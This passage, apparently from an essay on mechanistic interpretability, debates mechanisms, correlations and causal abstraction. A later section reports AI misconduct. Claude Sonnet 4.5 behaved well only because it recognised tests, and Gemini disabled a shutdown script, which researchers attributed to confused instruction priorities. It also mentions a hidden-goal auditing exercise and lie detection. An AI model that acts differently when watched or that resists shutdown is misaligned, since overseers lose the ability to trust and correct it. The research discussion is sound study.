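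Kästner and Crook answer six objections, conceding a good deal in some of their answers. Nobody has to inspect each of the 175 billion parameters in a model such as GPT-3, because patterns recur across them. People may lack concepts for what a network detects, but scientists often invent new ones. Neuroscientists have not explained the brain after decades of work, but unlike researchers studying a network, they cannot record and alter every part of it. Mechanistic research is slow, and developers may release new models faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook hope findings will carry over from one model to the next, and they suggest society could demand some mechanistic understanding before it adopts systems whose effects would be hard to reverse. They admit that such research will not predict everything a model does once people use it.

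The most serious of the six objections is that a network may not divide into parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook reply that this is a matter of degree, and that only a serious attempt to find such parts can settle the question for a given network. This is reasonable, but it means that requiring a mechanism may be asking for something that some networks don't have. They also accept that the expense of looking for a mechanism may be justified only where the stakes are high.

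### Mechanisms in small transformers

A true description of a network can still fail to explain it. Millière and Buckner call it the "re-description fallacy" to think that saying a language model predicts the next word or multiplies matrices settles what it is capable of. Even with a complete list of the model's calculations, nobody could see why it gave a particular answer. Millière and Buckner look for explanations at the level of the algorithm, which leave out most of the arithmetic but keep the steps that matter.

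Their account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, has this form. Where B follows A in a text, a head in the first layer records at B's position that the preceding word was A. When A appears again, a head in the second layer finds this record and raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. The two heads do this for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

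A study of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows more clearly what a mechanism can add to observation. They trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The networks learned to convert each number into a rotation. If the limit is 12, each unit is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network scores each possible answer by how well it would cancel the combined rotation.

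The networks first memorised the training examples and did badly on new sums. Much later in training, their accuracy on new sums rose abruptly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage. The algorithm had been forming gradually while accuracy was still low, and the abrupt rise came when training removed the memorised answers. Anyone watching only the outputs would have concluded that the ability appeared suddenly. Millière and Buckner acknowledge, however, that much of this research uses toy models, which are easier to interpret than large language models.

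### Four conditions on an explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a mechanism part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, which includes only explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself and not the software around it. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word. A chatbot adds a rule for choosing among the words, and often search tools or further models. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is therefore a system-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field settled on models for historical reasons, and they admit that this has a drawback, because systems are what act in the world. Knowing how one model works may reveal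 little about a group of interacting AI agents.

"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that exist. In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk. The story has causes and effects in the right order, but there is no aether. The condition is hard to check in a network, because the features that researchers cite are usually patterns whose existence they have to infer, rather than single neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend these features with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it would be a miracle if its parts corresponded to nothing real. Predictive success alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because Farr's formula also made successful predictions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi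 also require the activations to pass tests by intervention, and Farr's vapours were never tested that way.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations by statistics, by purpose and by law. Ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks, but this correlation does not explain the sales. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose but does not explain how it pumps. A metal rod's expansion when heated follows from the law that all metals expand when heated. The mechanism is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and lengthens the rod.

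They add that the chain must have no unexplained gaps. Snow's explanation of cholera would fail this condition, because he couldn't say how the agent made the gut release fluid. A rule that excludes his explanation is too strict, and it makes more sense to treat completeness as a matter of degree.

A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add a requirement from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Farr's theory of miasma was easy to vary. When deaths turned out to follow the water supply, he could answer that dirty water gives off vapour as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the idea into a formula,

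hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. An excuse added after the fact may improve the fit to the data, but it also makes the explanation more complex.

These conditions define a kind of explanation, but an explanation of that kind can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory faithfulness, which means that the intermediate values in the explanation match those in the network at every stage. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. For example, one program might add three numbers by starting with the first two, and another by starting with the last two. Their outputs always match, but their intermediate sums can differ. The project also assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call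 this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and acknowledge that they don't argue for it.

### What became of probes and attention

Much of the impatience with correlational findings comes from experience with probes and the inspection of attention weights. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an apparatus that measures the ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A successful probe is evidence only for the first, that the activations carry information about a property. The network must also use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

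Evidence from probes can mislead because a probe can learn a task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this with control tasks, in which they gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels. Since the labels meant nothing, a probe that scored well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that some popular probes had high accuracy but low selectivity. Control tasks solved only part of the problem, because probes can also recover properties that a network doesn't need. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed this by training networks on tasks for which certain linguistic properties were useless.

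Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in the same year, tests directly whether a network uses a property by erasing it and checking whether the network performs worse. The researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove from the activations the direction that the probe relies on, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the erasure hurt the network's performance. Their method is limited because it removes only information that a linear probe can detect.

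Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues then used the same technique to reverse a property instead of erasing it. They altered the activations of BERT, a language model, so that they misrepresented whether a word was inside a relative clause. BERT's errors in matching verbs to subjects changed as linguistic theory predicted. This is much better evidence that the model used the information than probe accuracy would be.

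Researchers still use probes as a first step. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello without being told the rules. Kenneth Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from its activations only with a non-linear probe. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's next moves changed to match. Linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept, whether a square was black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked when trained to detect whether a square belonged to the current player or the opponent.

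The dispute over attention began in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. They found that attention weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the actual weights may still play a part even if others would give the same output, and that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one expects of an explanation. Millière and Buckner consider attention patterns far too little evidence for strong conclusions about how information flows, partly because researchers can switch off many heads with little effect. But the account of induction heads also relies on where the heads attend. Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but researchers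 need an intervention to show whether the output depends on that information.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

Erasing a property can show that a network uses it, but an algorithm has several steps, and a mechanistic explanation has to describe all of them correctly. Causal abstraction is a method for checking whether it does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the fact that researchers already know every low-level cause in a network, since they have all the weights. They still lack a simpler description that is faithful to the details.

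Consider a network that adds three numbers correctly. A researcher suspects that it follows this algorithm:

S = x1 + x2, y = S + x3.

The researcher also guesses which activation in the network plays the role of S. To test both ideas, she chooses a base input, (1,2,3), and a source input, (4,5,6), and makes the same change to the algorithm and the network.

In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base input and the answer is 6. For the source input, S is 9. She runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 9. Geiger and colleagues describe this intervention as replacing the function that computes S with a constant. The third number is still 3, so the answer must be 9 + 3 = 12.

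She runs the network on the source input and records the activation she believes to be S. She then runs it on the base input, replaces that activation with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the network run normally. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If she is right about both the algorithm and the location of S, the network will output 12, which is the wrong answer for both inputs.

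One success is weak evidence, especially with this pair of inputs. Each source number is 3 higher than the base number in the same position, so an activation that carried the sum of any two inputs would also give 12. The source (4,5,7) is more informative. The table shows the output after the swap, assuming the rest of the network correctly adds whatever the activation leaves out.

| What the swapped activation carries | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,5,7) |
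|---|---:|---:|
| x1 + x2 | 12 | 12 |
| x2 + x3 | 12 | 13 |
| x1 + x3 | 12 | 13 |
| x3 alone | 9 | 10 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding change. If this accuracy is 100% over all possible pairs, S is a causal abstraction of that activation. If every variable of the algorithm can be matched to a part of the network in this way, the whole algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

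The measure can expose a false explanation that ordinary accuracy would miss. Suppose that the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and that the network adds x2 and x3 first. It gets every sum right. But if a researcher mistakes its intermediate sum for x1 + x2, the network's output after a swap matches the hypothesised algorithm's only when x1 − x3 is the same in the base and the source, which happens for 6.7% of pairs. The Stanford AI Lab, which explains the method with a similar network, reports that trained networks can also have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers can also train a network to give the right answers after swaps as well as on normal inputs, so that it learns the intended algorithm along with the task.

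### Finding the variable

The researcher in the example had to guess which activation to swap, because large networks have too many activations, and sets of activations, to try them all. According to the Stanford AI Lab, its researchers used probes and attribution scores to pick likely candidates, so correlational methods supplied the hypotheses that the interventions tested.

A harder problem is that no single neuron may carry S. Suppose that the adding network has two neurons, a and b, with

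a = S + 2·x3, b = 2·S − x3, y = (3a + b)/5.

The output is still S + x3. The base input (1,2,3) gives a = 9 and b = 3, and the source input (4,5,6) gives a = 21 and b = 12. Replacing only S with its source value should give 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping a alone gives 13.2, swapping b alone gives 7.8, and swapping both gives 15. The network does carry S, because (a + 2b)/5 always equals S. If the researcher changes this combination from 3 to 9 and keeps x3, which is (2a − b)/5, at 3, then a and b both become 15 and the output is (45 + 15)/5 = 12.

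Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It treats the activations of a layer as a point in space and looks for a rotation of the axes that places S on one axis or a few. The search begins with an arbitrary rotation. It swaps the values along the chosen axes between a base and a source run, rotates back, lets the network finish and compares the output with what the algorithm requires, here 12. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error and repeats this over many pairs, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search did not use. The restriction to rotations matters because a search that could use any mapping has been proven able to match almost any algorithm to a network.

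Researchers can measure and change every activation in a network exactly, which nobody can do with weather or an economy. Geiger and colleagues are therefore optimistic that such experiments can hold claims about networks to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification". However, this precision helps only with hypotheses that someone has thought to test.

### Mechanistic language without mechanistic evidence

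In a pilot study that appeared in February 2026, Joshi and colleagues examined whether 186 published claims met the standard of giving a mechanism. They scored each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for the method and once for the wording. Probing counted as level 1, ablation and patching as level 2, and tests of necessity or uniqueness as level 3. For the wording, "predicts" was level 1, "mediates" was level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" were level 3. They recorded a gap when a claim's wording scored higher than its method.

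Of the 185 scorable claims, 76 had a gap of one level and 23 had a gap of two, or 53.5% in total. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the strong wording. A typical one-level gap came from describing a patching experiment as finding "the circuit", and a typical two-level gap came from using "encodes" to describe a probe's result.

The figure depends heavily on which model scores the claims. Joshi and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the original annotations, and the human-led check against the original papers covered only 43 claims. When seven models rescored all the claims under identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% this time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the models was 0.66 for the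 level of the method but only 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

Their scoring rules also raised the figure. A cautious phrase such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper that used the phrase "the circuit" got no credit for a caveat elsewhere that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues excused the gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. They are also inconsistent about the most important verb, "encodes". Their scoring rules place it at level 3, but the checklist they offer to other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a level 1 claim.

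Joshi and colleagues stress that a gap does not make a finding false. One paper in their sample claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm and had a gap by their rules, although several groups had independently replicated its results. The study is still awkward for people who want mechanisms, because gaps were most common in the research closest to their ideal. In circuit discovery papers, an average of 64% of claims had a gap, compared with 35% in application papers. Most circuit researchers had intervened on their networks and measured real effects, but described those effects as if they already knew the mechanism.

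## The case that reliable prediction is enough

A life insurer who set premiums by Farr's elevation law could have made a profit without knowing how cholera spread. Some researchers think reliable prediction would likewise provide much of what people want from interpretability. People want to know when a model will fail or misbehave, and a pattern that forecasts this is useful to them whether or not it is part of the mechanism. The case has three versions, which rest on different premises.

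### Traces of an algorithm

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) make the philosophical case for prediction in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* Researchers often test an interpretation by using it to predict what an intervention will do. Li and colleagues propose using it to predict what a model will do with inputs unlike those it was trained on. They would like AI models to come with something like engineering tolerances, which specify where an instrument may fail. A pattern in the network can serve this purpose even if it is only a trace of an algorithm and not part of it. In their experiments with small transformers, certain attention patterns predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar inputs, even though some of those patterns worked against the rule.

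Suppose a training procedure produces 100 networks, half of which follow rule A on new inputs and half rule B. A pattern appears in 40 of the A networks and 10 of the B networks. Of the 50 networks with the pattern, 40 follow rule A, so seeing the pattern raises the probability of rule A from 50% to 80%, whatever the result of ablating it. Unit h3 in the toy network was also a trace, but it predicted the output across many inputs to a single network, whereas Li and colleagues rely on a correlation across many networks.

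Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist. Scientific realists hold that terms such as "quark" refer to things that exist, whereas instrumentalists, following the physicist Pierre Duhem, hold that science aims only to predict what people can observe. An instrumentalist about the mind may deny that beliefs and desires are real and still use them to predict what someone will do. Li and colleagues likewise treat the structure they see in attention patterns as part of their scientific model of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to refer to things that exist, which would rule out this approach.

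Their instrumentalism has limits. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical details that implement that algorithm. They aim at the first two levels and set aside the third. They say the traces let them guess which algorithm a model is executing, and they base their predictions on that guess. This sounds like realism about the algorithm combined with indifference to the parts that implement it.

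The method also needs many trained models to compare. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on tasks whose possible rules they already knew, and they acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. Nobody will train hundreds of copies of a leading language model to find which patterns predict which behaviour. Even if someone did, the correlation might hold only for models trained in the same way, just as elevation predicted cholera in London but not in Newcastle.

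### When the intervention misleads

Li and colleagues point out that other sciences also rely on correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to a difference in how well painkillers work. An anaesthetist could use this link to predict which patients will need more painkiller, even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change the dose they need.

Li and colleagues add that interventions can mislead, and give an example from gene editing. CRISPR uses an enzyme, Cas9, to cut DNA at a chosen place, so researchers can disable a gene and see what changes. Haapaniemi, Botla and colleagues (2018), in *CRISPR-Cas9 genome editing induces a p53-mediated DNA damage response*, found that the cut itself affected the human cells they studied. The protein p53, which helps to prevent cancer, responded to the damage by halting cell division. Cells without working p53 kept dividing, so the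 procedure selected for them. A cancer researcher who compared edited cells with unedited ones could therefore mistake an effect of losing p53 for an effect of the edited gene. Li and colleagues ask why mechanisms should be any easier to isolate in a highly non-linear neural network.

Ablation can have similar side effects. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, suggested that one attention head in a model may cancel part of another's output. Removing the first head would then also change the effect of the second, and a researcher might attribute to the first a function it doesn't have.

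Biologists kept using gene editing despite the p53 problem. Brown, Mair and colleagues (2019), in *CRISPR screens are feasible in TP53 wild-type cells*, objected that screens, in which researchers disable many genes to find which ones cells need, worked well in cells with normal p53. Haapaniemi and colleagues, in a published *Reply* (2019), reanalysed the raw data and counted 533 hits in the cells without p53 but only 170 in the cells with it. Bowden, Morales-Juarez and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel CRISPR-Cas9 screens clarify impacts of p53 on screen performance*, then ran the same screen of 852 genes in both kinds of cell. Working p53 made it harder to identify the genes whose loss harmed cells, but a well-designed screen still gave robust results. Researchers measured the side effect by removing p53, which is another intervention, so the episode supports careful controls more than a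 return to correlations.

### Large systems and short explanations

The second version of the case starts from the size of modern models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components linked by many weak, non-linear connections. Scientists do not usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules, and few psychologists try to quantify what every neuron contributes to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect AI models to make more sense at a higher level too.

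People who think reliable prediction is enough also argue that an explanation short enough to understand would leave out too much. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description captured what the model does, the model itself could presumably be far smaller. Much of its complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. A summary would omit those cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

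The dialogue on the usefulness of the field gives some idea of how much an explanation omits. Researchers replace a component with a program that does only what the explanation claims, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. If L is the model's average prediction error, then

share explained = (L_average − L_program) / (L_average − L_original),

where L_average is the error when the component always outputs its average value. If the error is 3.00 with the original component, 3.10 with the average and 3.08 with the program, the explanation accounts for 0.02/0.10, or 20%. For induction heads, participants put the figure at 10–20% if the program did nothing but strict induction. The best example they knew of was a head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which keeps the model from wrongly repeating words. The explanation accounted for 77% of its effect, but only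 30–40% when researchers made it more specific.

One participant thought such figures were far too low. By his rough calculation, an explanation of all of GPT-4 that accounted for less than 98% of its performance would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and might miss all of GPT-4's new capabilities. Another replied that GPT-4 probably improved on GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly everywhere. If so, an explanation that covered those places could be valuable even with a much lower score.

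Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", and they give five examples:

- Feature visualisations, introduced in 2015, generate images that strongly activate a neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
- A 2020 study found that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
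- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT. With a different dataset the pattern vanished.
- In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

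This list damages the case for correlational findings at least as much as the case for mechanisms. Feature visualisations and lists of activating sentences show what a neuron responds to, saliency maps concern the input, and sparse autoencoders describe activations. Only the Chinchilla study was an attempt to work out how the parts of a network produce a behaviour. The BERT neuron is an especially awkward example for anyone satisfied with patterns alone, because the pattern did not hold on new data.

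The argument from compression has a similar weakness. It works against a short explanation of an entire model, but researchers usually want to explain one behaviour, and a few sentences were enough to explain the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A probe is also a very short description of a model. If every summary fails on rare cases, the probe will too, since its training examples include few of them.

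The comparison with the weather conflates how large the units of an explanation should be with whether the explanation must be causal. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but their equations for pressure, temperature and wind imply what would happen if one of these changed. Causal abstraction likewise allows a single variable in an algorithm to correspond to a combination of many neurons. Representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, also relies on interventions. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strongest against the assumption that a model's behaviour divides neatly among small parts, but Kästner and Crook had already accepted that it may not.

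*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more conciliatory case for high-level regularities. It predicts a theory made up of mathematical laws about averages and other coarse quantities, which it calls learning mechanics. Some of these laws already exist, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. But they want to derive the laws from first principles, so they do not think a successful formula is enough either. A law about average performance, like Farr's law about average elevation, would also not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

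### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to find

The third version comes from people who had tried the mechanistic approach. Neel Nanda, who worked out how small transformers do modular addition, leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. His team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason.

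Researchers turned to these because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ideally, each of the features from which a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations would correspond to one concept. Each feature is a direction, and the autoencoder learns far more of them than there are neurons in the layer. For each input it decides how strongly to use each one. Training reduces the quantity

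Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² + λ·Σ|fⱼ|,

where the aᵢ are the original activations, the âᵢ are the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the fⱼ are the strengths of the features. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how much this matters.

Take a layer with two activations, 3 and 4, and an autoencoder with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first direction with strength 3 and the second with strength 4, for a total of 7, or the third alone with strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training penalises the total strength, so it favours the second option. Researchers then name the third feature based on which texts activate it. Some of the DeepMind team's autoencoders had about 131,000 features.

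Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder finds. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), therefore asked whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler tools could not. They tested them on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not occur in training. They expected a probe using only a few clean features to handle new disguises better than one using all the raw activations. Instead it did worse, and the ordinary linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect. Even a probe trained on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction did worse than the linear probe on the new disguises, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

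The features did help the team check its data. One that responded to question marks separated harmless from harmful requests very well, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well.

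Smith and colleagues could not explain why the autoencoders had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned those concepts badly. Other groups had also reported poor results when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. In March 2025 the team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and use them mainly for exploration.

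Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was the wrong one. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes, because classifiers that use a few sensible concepts may not generalise better than others. He saw the result as evidence more about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. He also did not count a linear probe used only to classify as interpretability. A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision rested on many disappointments, and that such a large gap still suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks seems right about the test, but a team that needed to detect harmful requests would still have chosen the linear probe.

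### Judging a method by a task

By the end of 2025 the team had turned this lesson into a general policy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives up complete reverse-engineering as the main goal. It recommends that researchers instead choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make very powerful AI safe, and measure progress with a proxy task they can attempt on current models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

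The team's main example involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model. Its rate of misconduct in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misconduct rose to about 8%. They understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and the simple direction worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders.

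In another case, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team says it used to think that methods that look inside a model were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does.

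In both examples, researchers changed something and observed the result, which is evidence of a causal effect, so neither is purely correlational. The pragmatists will use a pattern or a mechanism, whichever solves the problem. They want researchers to judge reverse-engineering by the same standard, but they don't say it should stop.

A forum post written in response, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that this standard will crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if it has to beat less demanding methods on a chosen metric, the projects that survive will be those that improved the metric rather than those that taught people something. The post gives the example of a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions may include things the activations do not contain,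 so such a tool could score well on a task and still give a false picture of the model.

### What success on a proxy shows

In a 2026 reply to the pragmatists, Joshi and colleagues agree that tests of behaviour are better than internal metrics such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. But researchers choose a proxy because they care about something else, usually how future models will behave in situations that nobody can test yet. Success on the proxy is informative about those situations only if it rules out other explanations that would also lead to success on the proxy but to failure at the real goal. Joshi and colleagues see the poor performance of sparse-autoencoder probes on new data as an example, because the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

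Sonnet 4.5's rise in bad behaviour from 0% to 8% has two possible explanations. Subtracting the direction may have removed the model's awareness of being tested and so revealed how it would otherwise behave. Alternatively, the direction may also have contained something related to misconduct, so that subtracting it created bad behaviour the model would never have shown. Only the first explanation would justify using the method to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The DeepMind team raises the second possibility itself and considers it unlikely but important to check.

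The pragmatists can answer that they already do much of what Joshi and colleagues ask. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector catching only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would pass a benchmark but miss real deception. It tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on a proxy without achieving the goal, and to test their methods on different kinds of data. A proxy can also test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This proxy was imperfect, because some of the second group could find the goal by searching the training data for suspicious documents.

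Checks of this kind rule out rival explanations one at a time. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state the conditions under which the evidence would leave only one explanation, or one class of equivalent explanations. They concede that the requirement depends on the task. A classifier needs less than an attempt to edit individual facts in a model, and a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration. The pragmatists' checks seem adequate for a monitor that people can retest whenever conditions change. They are less reassuring for a future model that can recognise its tests, because the explanations that matter may then predict different behaviour only in situations that researchers cannot stage. Google DeepMind usually recommends waiting for more capable models when current ones offer only very poor proxies.

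## The case that experiments leave many mechanisms possible

The pragmatists rule out rival explanations one at a time, which is practical if there are only a few. Other researchers think there may be thousands. These sceptics accept that explaining a network requires causal evidence, but they deny that passing the usual tests singles out one mechanism.

The sceptics' central concept, identifiability, comes from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence, or if every other one that fits is equivalent to it. In the toy network with tied inputs, observation could not distinguish h1 from h2, which is why researchers turn to interventions. The sceptics argue that interventions can leave the same kind of ambiguity.

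### Two circuits for one function

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive or, or XOR. It has four internal units, each of which is 0 unless its condition holds:

- p = 1 if at least one input is 1
- q = 1 if both inputs are 1
- r = 1 if only A is 1
- s = 1 if only B is 1

The network outputs 1 if p − q + r + s is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

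To find a circuit, a researcher keeps some units, sets the rest to 0 and checks whether the outputs are still right. If she keeps p and q, the sum is p − q, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. If she keeps r and s, the sum r + s has the same values. Both circuits make no errors and have two units, so a preference for small circuits doesn't help her choose. But they describe different algorithms, since the first checks for "at least one but not both" and the second checks for "only A or only B".

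*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines this situation for language models. A model shows circuit non-uniqueness on a task if two different circuits each keep nearly all of its performance. The overlap between the circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two XOR circuits share none, so their overlap is 0.

Further interventions help in this case. Setting p to 0 on the input (1,0) leaves the output at 1, because r is still 1. If p and q were the whole mechanism, the output would change to 0. Setting r to 0 instead also leaves the output at 1, because p is still 1. The network evidently runs both algorithms, and either is enough to produce the output.

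Stricter interventions do not always identify the mechanism. Suppose that a network copies its inputs x1, x2 and x3 into units u1, u2 and u3 and adds them all in one step. A researcher wrongly suspects that it first computes S = x1 + x2. She looks for S in a combination of units, as distributed alignment search does. With the base input (1,2,3) and the source input (4,5,7), she changes u1 + u2 from 3 to 9, its value for the source input, and keeps u1 − u2 at −1 and u3 at 3. The units become 4, 5 and 3, and the output is 12, as her algorithm predicts.

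A colleague suspects that the network starts with T = x2 + x3. He changes u2 + u3 from 5 to 12 and keeps u2 − u3 at −1 and u1 at 1, so the units become 1, 5.5 and 6.5. The output is 13, which matches his prediction of 1 + 12. Both algorithms will pass this kind of test on every pair of inputs, so both have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although the network does neither addition first. Each algorithm correctly summarises how the network responds to a certain set of interventions, but this does not establish the order in which the network works.

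### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They followed two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. They tried every possible circuit, kept those that got every output right on their own, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry its variables. They tried two algorithms and tested each possible placement of the variables with interchange interventions.

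| Question | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | The circuit alone gets every output right | 85 circuits |
| What does each neuron in it do? | The proposed gates fit the neurons' activations | 536 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | Both of the algorithms tried |
| Which neurons carry its variables? | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

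A network with six hidden neurons had more than 45,000 explanations, and none of the tests narrowed them to one. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

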